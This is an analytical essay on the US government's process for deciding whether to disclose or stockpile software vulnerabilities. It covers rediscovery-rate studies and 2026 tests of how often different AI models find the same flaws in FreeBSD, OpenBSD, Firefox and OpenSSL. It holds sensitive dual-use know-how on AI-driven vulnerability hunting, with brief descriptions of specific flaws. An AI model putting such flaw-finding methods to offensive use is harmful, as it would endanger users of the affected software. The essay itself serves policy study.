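Several questions concern patching. Would the vendor fix the flaw? How soon would customers install the patch, and what percentage would still lack it a year later? Would attackers reverse-engineer the patch by comparing the old and new code to find the flaw? These questions matter because disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If most firewall owners never update, criminals could learn from the patch about a hole that only the NSA had known of. Disclosure is much more attractive for a flaw in a browser that updates itself overnight than for one in a water plant controller that the operator can't easily switch off.

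When weighing a flaw's intelligence value, the board asks whether "alternative means exist" to get the same benefit. The firewall flaw might give the NSA access to an important foreign ministry, but if the agency already has an informant there or a second flaw in the same product, it loses little by disclosing this one. The NSA is best placed to estimate how much the flaw adds to its other sources, but it also has the most reason to give a high estimate. Defensive departments may struggle to challenge a claim about secret sources, although the CIA and the NSA's own defensive staff also sit on the board and might help.

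Daniel's nine questions from 2014 already covered most of these subjects. The 2017 list adds detail on how many people will patch, how much attackers will learn from a patch, and what disclosure might reveal about intelligence methods. It omits the question about using a flaw briefly before disclosing it, though the charter describes retention as temporary.

The charter mentions prevalence, reliance and severity as factors and calls for "repeatable techniques or methodologies" as far as practical, but it provides no weights or scoring system. It does not specify how much intelligence would justify leaving ten thousand firewalls vulnerable, or how likely rediscovery has to be before the board should disclose. Two boards could therefore answer every question the same way and still reach opposite decisions.

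Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, doubts that anyone has a reliable formula for the risk. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds this hard. The company may know how many of its own customers run a piece of code, but resellers and other manufacturers also build that code into medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment. A government agency would presumably know less. Her objection to false precision is fair, but officials still have to compare the risks with the benefits, and without weights, outsiders can't check whether they do it consistently.

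### Flaws that skip the review

Some flaws never reach the board. The charter excludes weaknesses that come from bad settings, the misuse of ordinary features, or devices built with no security. It also excludes flaws that government researchers and incident responders already intend to disclose quickly. These exclusions seem sensible, since waiting for a monthly meeting would only delay the warning.

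Two other exclusions are more troubling. An agency may withhold a flaw from review because of an agreement with a partner or because of a sensitive operation. The details are in the classified annex. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports them directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many each department has excluded.

Partners include foreign governments and private sellers. Zero Day explains that a seller needs a secrecy agreement if it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers, because a patch would end those sales. This makes the exemption hard to defend under NOBUS. If the seller has other customers, the American agency has good reason to think that others hold the flaw too, yet it may still be able to avoid the review. When a flaw comes from a foreign intelligence service, at least one other government also has it, though this is less worrying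 if that government is an ally.

An agency can use a flaw without review if it knows too little about it, as the FBI did in 2016. The bureau wanted to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. According to Healey, it paid a reported six-figure sum to use a tool that broke into the phone, but did not buy the details of the underlying flaw and signed an agreement not to seek them. EPIC quotes the FBI as saying that it therefore had too little information for a meaningful review. James Comey, then the FBI's director, called the process "informal" and said the bureau had not arranged the purchase to avoid it.

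Apple could not repair the flaw, and every other owner of that model remained exposed to whoever else had the tool. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, thought the FBI should have submitted the case, but Comey worried that if the government told Apple, the company would fix the flaw and "then we're back where we started from".

In another case, the FBI used a flaw in the Firefox browser to hack up to 1,300 computers during an investigation of a child abuse website. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked to join the case to learn about the flaw, but the judge refused. The judge also ruled that prosecutors could not use the resulting evidence against one defendant unless they revealed the flaw. The government would not say whether the flaw had gone through the equities process. EPIC complains that when an agency keeps a flaw secret, outsiders can't tell whether the board approved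 this or never saw the flaw.

### How many flaws the government keeps

In autumn 2015 the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, counting only products made or used in the United States. It had kept some of the other 9% for national security reasons, and vendors had fixed the rest before it could tell them.

The 91% figure leaves out a lot. It does not cover products that Americans neither make nor use, such as some foreign firewalls. A senior NSA official later told Healey that the retained share also excluded flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in software that the vendor no longer updates. More importantly, the NSA did not give a total or say how long it had waited before disclosing. It could have exploited a flaw for three years, disclosed it and truthfully counted it in the 91%. The percentage also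 counts a minor flaw in an obscure program the same as a serious one in Windows.

Healey and his students used the 91% disclosure rate to estimate how many flaws the government kept each year. According to a leaked budget, the NSA had $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities in 2013. At $100,000 each, that would pay for about 250, of which the agency would keep about 25. The team assumed that the NSA found as many flaws itself as it bought, and that other agencies together bought about the same number, which brought the total kept to 75 a year. In a version with higher prices, the NSA bought 44 flaws in commercial products and kept about 5, for a total of 15 a year. Healey concluded that the government had probably kept dozens a year before 2014.

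A weak point in the calculation is that it applies the 91% disclosure rate to flaws the NSA bought. It seems unlikely that an agency would spend up to $1 million on a flaw and then give it to the vendor nine times out of ten. If the NSA kept all 44 of the commercial flaws in the version that assumes higher prices, the same method gives 132 a year instead of 15. If it kept all 250 in the version that assumes lower prices, the total would be 750. Healey allowed that the true figure might be in the low hundreds but thought this improbable.

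Healey estimated with "high confidence" that, after the White House took over, the government kept fewer than ten flaws a year. His best evidence was a press report that in one year, probably 2015, the board had reviewed about 100 flaws and kept about two. A former NSC official who had worked on the process later cited the same numbers in print.

Healey also pointed out that the security company Symantec had counted only 54 zero-days used by attackers worldwide in 2015. He reasoned that if the United States, China, Russia and others were each keeping hundreds, researchers should have caught more. This argument is weaker because intelligence agencies try hard to avoid detection.

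He estimated that the whole American stock was in the dozens, and thought it would be hard to get above 50 or 60. He assumed that agencies use up about half of their flaws each year and that others find or fix more. In a simplified version, if a government adds 25 flaws a year and loses half its stock each year, the stock settles at about 50. If it then adds only five a year, the stock falls to 30 after one year and 20 after two.

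Healey's estimate depends heavily on how long a flaw lasts. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND of one privately held set of flaws, which generally lasted seven years or more. Adding 25 flaws a year that each last seven years would give a stock of 175. That figure ignores flaws that an agency gives away by using them, so the true number may be between Healey's estimate and 175. Both figures are far below the thousands that some people feared.

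The first official count came out in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In the 2023 fiscal year (October 2022 to September 2023), the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time, and the other 10 were cases reconsidered from earlier years.

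Those ten are the most informative part because they confirm that the board had been keeping at least ten flaws and that the yearly review sometimes reverses earlier decisions. The report does not give the reasons. Perhaps the flaws had stopped yielding intelligence, or the government had caught somebody else using them. Zero Day noted that the second reason, if confirmed, would help the public judge how often rivals hold the flaws that American agencies keep.

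The report also omits how many flaws the board kept. If the board still disclosed 91% of new submissions, it kept about three besides the 29 it disclosed; if it disclosed only half, it kept 29. The 29 disclosures are also far fewer than the roughly 98 that the leaked numbers imply for 2015. The published numbers don't show whether agencies submitted fewer flaws, sent more of them straight to vendors under the exemption for quick disclosure, or kept a larger share.

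No one seems to know whether the disclosures helped, either. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the number of the 39 flaws that vendors had patched "is unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Yet under the charter, the agency that discloses a flaw is expected to follow up with the vendor. Agencies may do this case by case without anyone adding up the results. But a record of past patches could give the board evidence for its questions about patching, which are among the most important it has to answer.

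### Making the process harder to ignore

A president can change most of the process without Congress, because it is policy rather than law. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread around the world using EternalBlue, a leaked NSA exploit. Days later, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have put the review board into law with the Secretary of Homeland Security as its chair. The bill did not pass, and the White House published the charter for the process in November 2017.

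Congress did make reporting compulsory. A December 2019 provision, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell the congressional intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded from review, by category. Those numbers are classified, but an unclassified appendix must include the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched. Since 2022, the director has had to publish that appendix. Intelligence agencies must also tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit.

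When Zero Day checked in early 2025, only the 2023 appendix was available, though the requirement dated from 2018. An aide to Wyden said even the classified reports did not give the committees enough information for proper oversight. Wyden's office wanted to know how often the board was unanimous, how often the agencies that use flaws outvoted those that defend against them, and how many final decisions came from appeals. None of these totals would identify a flaw, so the case for keeping them secret looks weak.

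Some of the most detailed proposals for reform came from people who supported the process. In June 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former NSC officials, recommended putting the process in an executive order, reviewing retained flaws periodically, publishing an annual report and moving the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security. Healey endorsed these ideas and also wanted retired industry experts with security clearances to advise the board. He would have forbidden agencies to use a flaw before the board had approved it, so that they could not delay the review until they had got all the use they could from the flaw.

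The 2017 charter adopted the periodic review and promised an annual report with an unclassified summary, though it guaranteed the report only to agencies and the NSC. It left the secretariat at the NSA and kept the exemption for secrecy agreements, which Healey had wanted to close. Its public text does not ban using a flaw while the board deliberates.

In Britain, GCHQ, the counterpart of the NSA, runs the equities process itself, without a board of ten agencies like the American one. It published a description of the process in November 2018, and by its own count it had disclosed 20 flaws in the first four months of 2016. As in the United States, the starting point is disclosure, and officials must review retained flaws at least once a year. GCHQ's experts first try to agree. Harder cases go to an equity board and then to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre,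 GCHQ's defensive arm, and the most difficult can reach the Foreign Secretary. The head of the centre therefore has more power than the NSA's defensive staff have in the American process, but still works for the agency that wants to use the flaw. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how GCHQ applies the process, an outside check that the American system lacks.

### Whether the process is worth having

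Other critics thought that the government should disclose less, or that the review was a waste of effort. Mike Tanji, a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that intelligence agencies should not put the security of the internet above their own missions. In August 2016 Aitel, the former NSA scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked at GCHQ, saw "no clear evidence" that the zero-days used by Russia and China overlapped with those used by American intelligence. If they did not overlap, disclosure would deprive the United States of intelligence without removing the flaws that Russia and China used, as in Joyce's argument.

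Healey answered that protecting the internet and American business had been official policy under three administrations. Intelligence agencies may not have that job, but the White House does, and needs a way to weigh it against spying. Inglis, of the NSA, made a similar point when he told Healey that the process was about "checks and balances" and was never meant to make the agency as efficient as possible. He also warned that the agency's staff were "not the smartest guys on the planet", so others might well find the same flaws.

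This is a good argument for having a review, but it does not show how many flaws the board should disclose. A board that accepted Aitel and Tait's claim, or served under a president who cared more about offence, could follow every step of the charter and still retain nearly everything. Healey told Zero Day in 2025 that he could easily imagine the default changing to keeping a flaw "unless there is a reason to disclose". By September 2026 his own view of the process had changed too. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argued that AI was finding so many flaws that the system Healey had defended and Daniel had run needed to change.

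Aitel and Tait's claim also has a gap. American officials see only some of the zero-days that Russia and China use, so a lack of evidence for overlap may just mean that nobody has looked at enough of them. Even if the Russian and Chinese services hold none of the same flaws today, a criminal or another government could find one next month. Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former official, argued in 2015 that if the United States routinely disclosed zero-days after a limited time, it would destroy their value as weapons for everyone, without a treaty or verification. That would work only if other countries relied on many of the same flaws. Both Nye's argument and Aitel and Tait's objection depend on how often separate searches find the same flaw. That rate is unknown, and Healey's reply to the critics did not include a figure for it.

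## How often two parties found the same flaw before AI

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, which is the chance that a second party independently finds the flaw within a stated period, usually a year. Secrecy exposes the public to little danger if the rate is close to zero, and to more as the rate rises, because someone else is more likely to find the flaw.

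People argued about this rate for years with very little data. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that rediscovery was so rare that hunting for flaws did more harm than good, because each patch revealed a hole that attackers would never have found on their own. Ozment responded in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) with data from Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited more than one finder for 14 flaws, just under 8% of the total. That share was hard to dismiss as negligible, though it was uncertain. Some of those finders may have worked together, which would make the figure too high, but outsiders had only a short time to send in a second report before the patch came out, which would make it too low.

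### One group's private exploits

The RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, a kind of data outsiders rarely see. The records came from a private research group, which the study calls BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection is a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's stock. The records leave out another 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

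Three analysts established when BUSBY had found each flaw, then searched the public record for signs that anyone else had found it. They counted a flaw as dead if anyone had described it publicly, even as an ordinary bug. By March 2016, outsiders had published the flaws behind 75 of the 207 exploits. BUSBY had given away eight more itself, and 66 were still secret in current products. The rest were in abandoned products, had disappeared when the vendor rewrote the code for other reasons, or had an uncertain status.

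Nobody could know how long the 66 secret flaws would last, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The 127 exploits with good enough dates lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. The median was about five years, because a few exploits that lasted very long raised the average. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Zero Day's summary overstates these results when it says the flaws generally lasted seven years or more, since only about 42% did.

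The study's best-known number is a rediscovery rate of about 5.7% a year. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock of flaws once a year and throws out the dead ones. They calculated the share that had died in each year and took the median, 5.76%. An organisation that checked every 90 days would typically find that 0.87% had died, while one that waited the full 14 years would find that 40% had.

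But the published rate of 5.7% a year does not fit an average life of 6.9 years. In their survival analysis, Ablon and Bogart assumed that flaws face a constant risk of death, which they estimated at 0.145 a year. A flaw's chance of dying within a year is then 1 − e^(−0.145), or about 13.5%, more than twice the published rate. The share was even higher for new flaws, as 26 of the 127 exploits (about 20%) died in their first year.

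Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each calculation includes. The yearly stock contains flaws in abandoned products, flaws removed when code was rewritten, and flaws of uncertain status, and few of these could ever count as a new death. The survival analysis leaves them out, which may make its 13.5% somewhat too high. The 5.7% is also a median of years that varied widely. It is a fair estimate of the share of a mixed stock that dies in a typical year, but it probably understates the risk to a flaw that still works.

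### Duplicate reports from the public

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how many of the serious flaws reported to software developers had at least one duplicate report from a different party. Developers often mark a report as a duplicate when someone else has already reported the same flaw. For example, a researcher known as SkyLined reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser on 3 February 2011, and David Westin of Microsoft reported it 11 days later.

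The first version of Herr and colleagues' paper, published in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year. They combined that rate with an estimate of the NSA's stock of flaws to suggest that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr told CyberScoop that with a rate so high, the number of retained flaws "should be lower or subject to more aggressive scrutiny".

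The team then found that it had been wrong to trust the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database. Many came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automatic testing system, reporting the same flaw repeatedly, and others from one person sending several reports. In October 2017 Herr and colleagues published a revision, after checking Chrome's duplicates by hand and filtering Firefox's more strictly. The rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points, and the overall rate was 12.7%. They also withdrew the calculation about the NSA, because nobody outside government knows what the flaws it holds are like.

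| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Flaws with a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is unreliable. Its two duplicates do not include Heartbleed, the field's most famous double discovery, because the project credited only Neel Mehta with finding it.

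For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicate reports arrived within a month of the first report, and the numbers levelled off after a few months. Once a patch is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so the count stops. A flaw that an agency keeps secret gets no patch, so other people can go on finding it for years, even if nobody else finds it in the first month.

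In a newer study, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected reports up to September 2022 for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. In the versions ordinary people use, 8.63% of Chromium flaws and 9.27% of Firefox flaws had been reported by at least two people. These rates are lower than Harvard's for the same browsers, though they cover minor flaws as well as serious ones.

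Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to patch such a flaw. If people had kept rediscovering the flaws at the same pace for a full year, the rediscovery rate would have been about 33% instead of 8.63%. That estimate is probably too high, because duplicate reports tend to come early. Still, rates from public reports are likely to understate the chance that someone else will find a flaw that stays open all year.

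### Why the studies disagree

In 2017 RAND's estimate was 5.7% and Harvard's was up to 20%. RAND's survival analysis gave 13.5%, close to Harvard's revised figure of 12.7%. That closeness is partly luck, because the two teams measured different events. RAND counted how often an outsider published a flaw that a private group already held, while Harvard counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to its developer.

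The flaws also differed. BUSBY's researchers picked flaws they could turn into working exploits, while public databases contain many that nobody could use. The Harvard paper includes figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, in which firms pay outsiders to report flaws. Bugcrowd received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws, but for 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity grades. A second party may therefore be less likely to find the flaws that an agency most wants.

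How often two groups find the same flaw also depends on how they search. Many public researchers use fuzzers, programs that feed junk input to software until it crashes. Ablon and Bogart report that some private groups prefer to read the code by hand, and they cite a test in which fuzzers found less than 2% of the flaws that researchers had planted in a product. Two groups can search the same browser for years with little overlap if one reads the code and the other uses a fuzzer, but they may often find the same flaws if both use the same fuzzer. The Harvard team counted those matches as rediscovery, which seems right because a rival can download the fuzzer too.

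Another difficulty is deciding when two flaws are the same. For 24 of BUSBY's exploits, somebody had published a flaw in the same stretch of code. BUSBY's flaw also died in 13 of those cases, but in nine it was still secret when the study ended. A looser definition of "the same flaw" would have given a higher rate.

Both studies also miss anyone who finds a flaw and tells no one. Ablon and Bogart note that a researcher may stay silent because, for example, they are saving the flaw for a hacking contest with prize money, work for a government, or find the vendor unpleasant to deal with. Several other parties could have known about some of the 66 flaws that Ablon and Bogart counted as secret.

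Finally, researchers concentrate on the same targets. Bounties and large numbers of users draw them to Chrome and Android, and news of one flaw draws them to similar ones. After people learned that Stuxnet had used flaws in the handling of fonts, so many researchers looked for font flaws that they nearly eliminated the whole class. This crowding makes others more likely to find an agency's flaws, because agencies usually want flaws in the popular products that attract the most researchers.

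The flaws that BUSBY bought did not last long either. Of the nine it bought from outside researchers, seven died, after an average of less than a year and a half. Nine is too few to prove anything, but an agency that buys flaws should not assume they will last 6.9 years.

An agency needs to know how often foreign agencies find the same flaws and also keep them secret, and none of this measures that directly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy worry most about these cases. Unlike a public researcher's report, a foreign agency's secret discovery does not lead to a patch.

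Ablon and Bogart could not get data from a rival group, so they used public discoveries instead and conceded that this rests on a "weak assumption". They thought the overlap between two secret groups might be higher than 5.7%, because such groups use similar methods, or lower, because a group that already has a few flaws in a product has little reason to look for more. The Harvard team found one small piece of direct evidence in the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA tools. Of five serious flaws in the leak, somebody else had already found and used one (20%), and it had a patch.

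### From a yearly rate to the risk over several years

A modest yearly rate adds up over time. If r is the chance that somebody finds a flaw in one year, the flaw escapes with probability 1 − r. It escapes for t years in a row with probability (1 − r)^t. The chance that somebody finds it within t years is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^t.

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 5.7% a year, the chance over 6.9 years is 1 − 0.943^6.9, or about 33%. At 20% a year it is about 79%. The table also includes the two rates in between and shows how many flaws an agency holding 50 should expect others to find each year. Fifty is close to Healey's estimate of the American stock.

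| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | One flaw, within 6.9 years | Stock of 50, finds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, share of the whole stock | 33% | 2.9 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 61% | 6.4 |
| 13.5% | Ablon and Bogart, from the average life | 63% | 6.8 |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of the withdrawn range | 79% | 10 |

The 33% figure is no reason for reassurance, because it combines two contradictory RAND numbers. In the survival data, outsiders had found about 58% of the flaws by the seventh year.

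Even at the lowest rate, 5.7% a year, the risk to a whole stock of flaws is high. Each flaw will probably stay secret for the year, but with 50 independent flaws, the chance that nobody finds any of them is 0.943^50, or about 5%. The chance that somebody finds at least one is therefore about 95%.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that flaws are found independently. If all 50 flaws were instead of one kind, so that whoever found one would find them all, the chance of losing any in a given year would fall to 5.7%, but the agency would lose all 50 at once. The average loss would still be 2.9 flaws a year. An agency that collects many similar flaws therefore has losses in fewer years, but loses many more flaws when it does.

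A rival that found a flaw could soon exploit it. BUSBY's researchers typically took 22 days to build a working exploit once they had a flaw, and they finished 71% of their exploits within a month. Under the American process, an agency may keep a flaw for a year before it has to reconsider that decision.

### Why a new search tool breaks the formula

The formula also assumes a constant yearly rate, which even RAND's data fit only roughly. About 20% of the exploits died in their first year, but only 10 of the 96 still under observation died in the second. This is probably because people find the easy flaws first. If so, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is probably hard to find, and an agency has some reason to expect it to last.

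When a better tool for finding flaws arrives, many people start finding the same kinds of flaws at about the same time, including old ones that earlier methods had missed. Ozment noted in 2005 that a new technique can cause a spike in discoveries, which violates the assumptions of the statistical models researchers were borrowing from software testing. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Ozment later criticised the assumption that discoveries are independent.

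Suppose an agency keeps a flaw for five years and expects a constant 5.7% chance each year that someone else will find it. It would put the five-year risk at about 25%. If a new tool raises the annual rate to 20% after the third year, the five-year risk is 1 − 0.943^3 × 0.8^2, or about 46%. The agency could not have predicted the increase from its records of the first three years.

These measurements all end by September 2022, before AI models could search large programs for flaws on their own. The studies describe people using fuzzers and reading code by hand, which was often slow. RAND's figure may be low partly because few people were willing to do that reading. AI models can now do much of it, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. If different developers' models also tend to find the same flaws, an agency can no longer treat a flaw's long survival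 as a sign that rivals will keep missing it.

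## Whether different AI models find the same flaws

An agency that keeps a flaw secret needs to know whether a rival's model would find the same flaw, and it can't learn this from the number of flaws that AI developers report their models finding. Tests from 2026 suggest that different models often find the same obvious mistakes in web software. The overlap is much smaller for subtle flaws in older, more complex code such as encryption libraries, where a flaw is often worth more to spies.

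### How a model searches code

An AI system looks for flaws much as a human reviewer does. It reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to test the guess, and reports a flaw if the program misbehaves as expected. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used this method. They gave each copy of the model a program on an isolated machine and told it little more than to find a vulnerability. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and serious.

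They also told each copy to focus on a different file, because otherwise the copies might have found "the same bug hundreds of times". Copies of one model therefore tend to find the same flaws unless somebody directs them to different parts of the code.

Models from different companies might also find the same flaws. Their developers train them on much of the same public code, and users point them at the same popular projects. Searches are also cheap enough to repeat. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, and found several dozen flaws besides the 27-year-old one. More people are searching this way, too. *SoK* (2026) reports that the number of entries crediting an AI system in the public catalogue of flaws grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026.

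Searches may also find different flaws. Models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model can take different paths through the same code. Search teams have different tools and budgets, and some code is private. Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie, argued that models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular web frameworks. They expected worse results on industrial controllers, medical devices and custom banking software, unless an expert in those systems guided the model.

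If they are right, a flaw in an unusual system is more likely to stay exclusive than one in a browser. Closed code gives only partial protection, though. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos can also analyse programs whose source code is secret.

### What Mythos found, and what cheaper models found again

Firefox shows how many more flaws a better model can find. In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for only 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement that Schneier reproduces. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. At least one flaw that Mozilla describes from this work was 20 years old.

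These totals don't show how far the two models overlap. Mozilla had already repaired the flaws that Opus found, so Mythos could not have found them. Of the 423 security flaws Mozilla fixed in April, roughly 37 came from running other AI models in the same system, and about as many came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla also removes new finds that duplicate known ones, which makes sense for repairing a browser but hides the overlap.

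AISLE, a company that sells AI-based flaw finding, tested more directly whether different models find the same flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Within days of the Mythos announcement, he gave small, cheap models the code in which Mythos had found two of its best-known flaws. Several were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

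All eight models spotted a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use. The code copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. Only one of the eight fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, in which a number far outside the normal range makes two contradictory checks both succeed. Another model, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code secure.

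Fort made the task much easier by giving the models the relevant function and explaining where its data came from. Someone searching FreeBSD from scratch has to find that function among millions of lines of code. The models also raised many false alarms, and most of them still reported the flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for citing Fort's test as proof of much more than it had shown. No cheap model had searched a large program and found the flaws that Mythos found. Fort himself was clear about this limit.

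In a follow-up with less help, Fort's *System Over Model* gave six models the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file without saying which function to examine. Each model tried three times, and 13 of the 18 attempts found the flaw. With several rounds of checking added, only one of 18 attempts on the repaired file raised a false alarm.

Fort then had GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, search the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. The model reported hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. When Fort had five other models search the file containing that error, each found it in at least two of three attempts. All this work cost less than $100 in model fees.

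The search of the whole kernel shows that a cheap model can find real flaws without much guidance, but not that it would have found the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos found. Even if that flaw had been among the hundreds of candidates, somebody would still have had to recognise it. That step would be more likely to stop a casual attacker than an intelligence agency, which has the resources to check every candidate.

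### When many models search the same program

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran a better test of overlap because their models did not start from flaws another model had already found. Twenty-four American and Chinese models each searched the same program twice. The program was a service that passes requests to AI models, written in TypeScript, a common language for web software. Nobody had published its flaws, so the models could not recall them from training data. Other models then reviewed each reported flaw, and a new flaw counted only if a working demonstration confirmed it.

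The models found 265 security flaws between them. The most successful, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, found 160 over its two runs, or 60%. Thirty-eight flaws, about 14%, were each found by only one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude that a company should use several models if it wants to find every flaw.

At least two models found each of the other 227 flaws. The 24 models made 2,220 finds in total, counting a flaw once for each model that found it, so an average of about eight models found each flaw. Only 38 of those finds, or 1.7%, were of flaws that no other model found. An agency that used one of these models while its rivals used all the others could have expected almost none of the flaws it found to be NOBUS.

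A single rival would have found fewer of these flaws. The totals imply that another model found, on average, at least 37% of the flaws the first had found. Before AI, Herr and colleagues estimated that 12.7% of serious flaws were reported a second time, counting reports from anyone.

These figures probably exaggerate how often two spy agencies would find the same flaws. The models all received the same instructions and shortlist of about 150 files, but agencies would choose their own targets and methods. Most of the flaws were of only medium severity, and the program's developers might dismiss some as acceptable risks. Results from a single web program are also weak evidence about operating systems.

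In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of software, using 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL. They gave ten small models the files containing the flaws, without saying what was wrong. A model got credit only if it identified the same cause, attack conditions and effect.

GPT-5.6 luna found the most flaws, 65 of the 95 in four attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, found 62. The ten models found about 51 each on average and 85 together. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, a language used mainly for websites, but only 31% of those in C. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in web languages, while nine of the 11 that no model found in the main version of the test were in C.

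This difference matters for NOBUS because most operating systems and encryption libraries are written in C and related languages. It suggests that an agency has a better chance of keeping a flaw in OpenSSL to itself than one in a hospital's web portal. But even 31% is high, and the ten models were small. The test was easier than a real search because it supplied the right files and because the flaws were already public, so some models may have seen them in training. All the researchers worked for or with AISLE, which has a commercial interest in showing that good flaw-finding does not require the biggest models.

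### How much protection randomness gives

A single AI search is unreliable. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports that ten identical AI searches of Pillow, an image-handling library, flagged a total of 243 places in the code. Only 56 appeared in all ten searches, and 55 appeared in just one. A typical search flagged 55% of the total.

A rival that misses a flaw by chance may find it by searching again. On average, three runs found 76% of the places in the Pillow code, and five found 86%. In the test by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GLM-5.3 cost 87 cents per confirmed flaw and its cheaper version about five cents, so most governments could afford to search more than once.

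Running a model repeatedly helps less when it consistently misses the same flaws. In Simecek and colleagues' test, one attempt by each of the four best models found about 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four attempts by the best model. A rival with access to several models therefore has an advantage over one that runs a single model repeatedly, though the advantage was small in this test.

Obvious flaws also recur more reliably than unusual ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared five identical AI searches of small JavaScript programs with the results of a conventional code scanner. When a model and the scanner found the same flaw, the model found it in all five searches 85% of the time. Of the models' other reports, 14% appeared in all five searches and half appeared in only one. Some of these other reports were probably false alarms, so the figures may understate how reliably models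 find real but unusual flaws again.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two searches find only a few of the same flaws, many more are probably still undiscovered. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch another batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose model A finds 100 flaws in a program, model B finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. B has found 20 of A's 100 flaws, or one in five. If A's flaws are typical, B has also found about one in five of all the flaws in the program. B's 80 flaws are then a fifth of the total, which must be about

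100 × 80 / 20 = 400.

Together the models have found 160 different flaws, which leaves about 240 that neither has found. If an American agency owns model A and a Chinese agency owns model B, the Chinese agency has also found one in five of the flaws the American agency found.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. If the program really contained 880 flaws, 40 easy to find and 840 hard, model A might find 30 of the easy ones and 70 of the hard ones, while model B might find 20 and 60, respectively.

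B found half of the easy flaws, so it should have found about 15 of A's 30. It found only one in 14 of the hard ones, so it should have found about five of A's 70. The lists still contain 100 and 80 flaws with 20 in common, so the formula gives 400, but the true number is more than twice that. Statisticians call this problem unequal catchability, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites earlier work on it.

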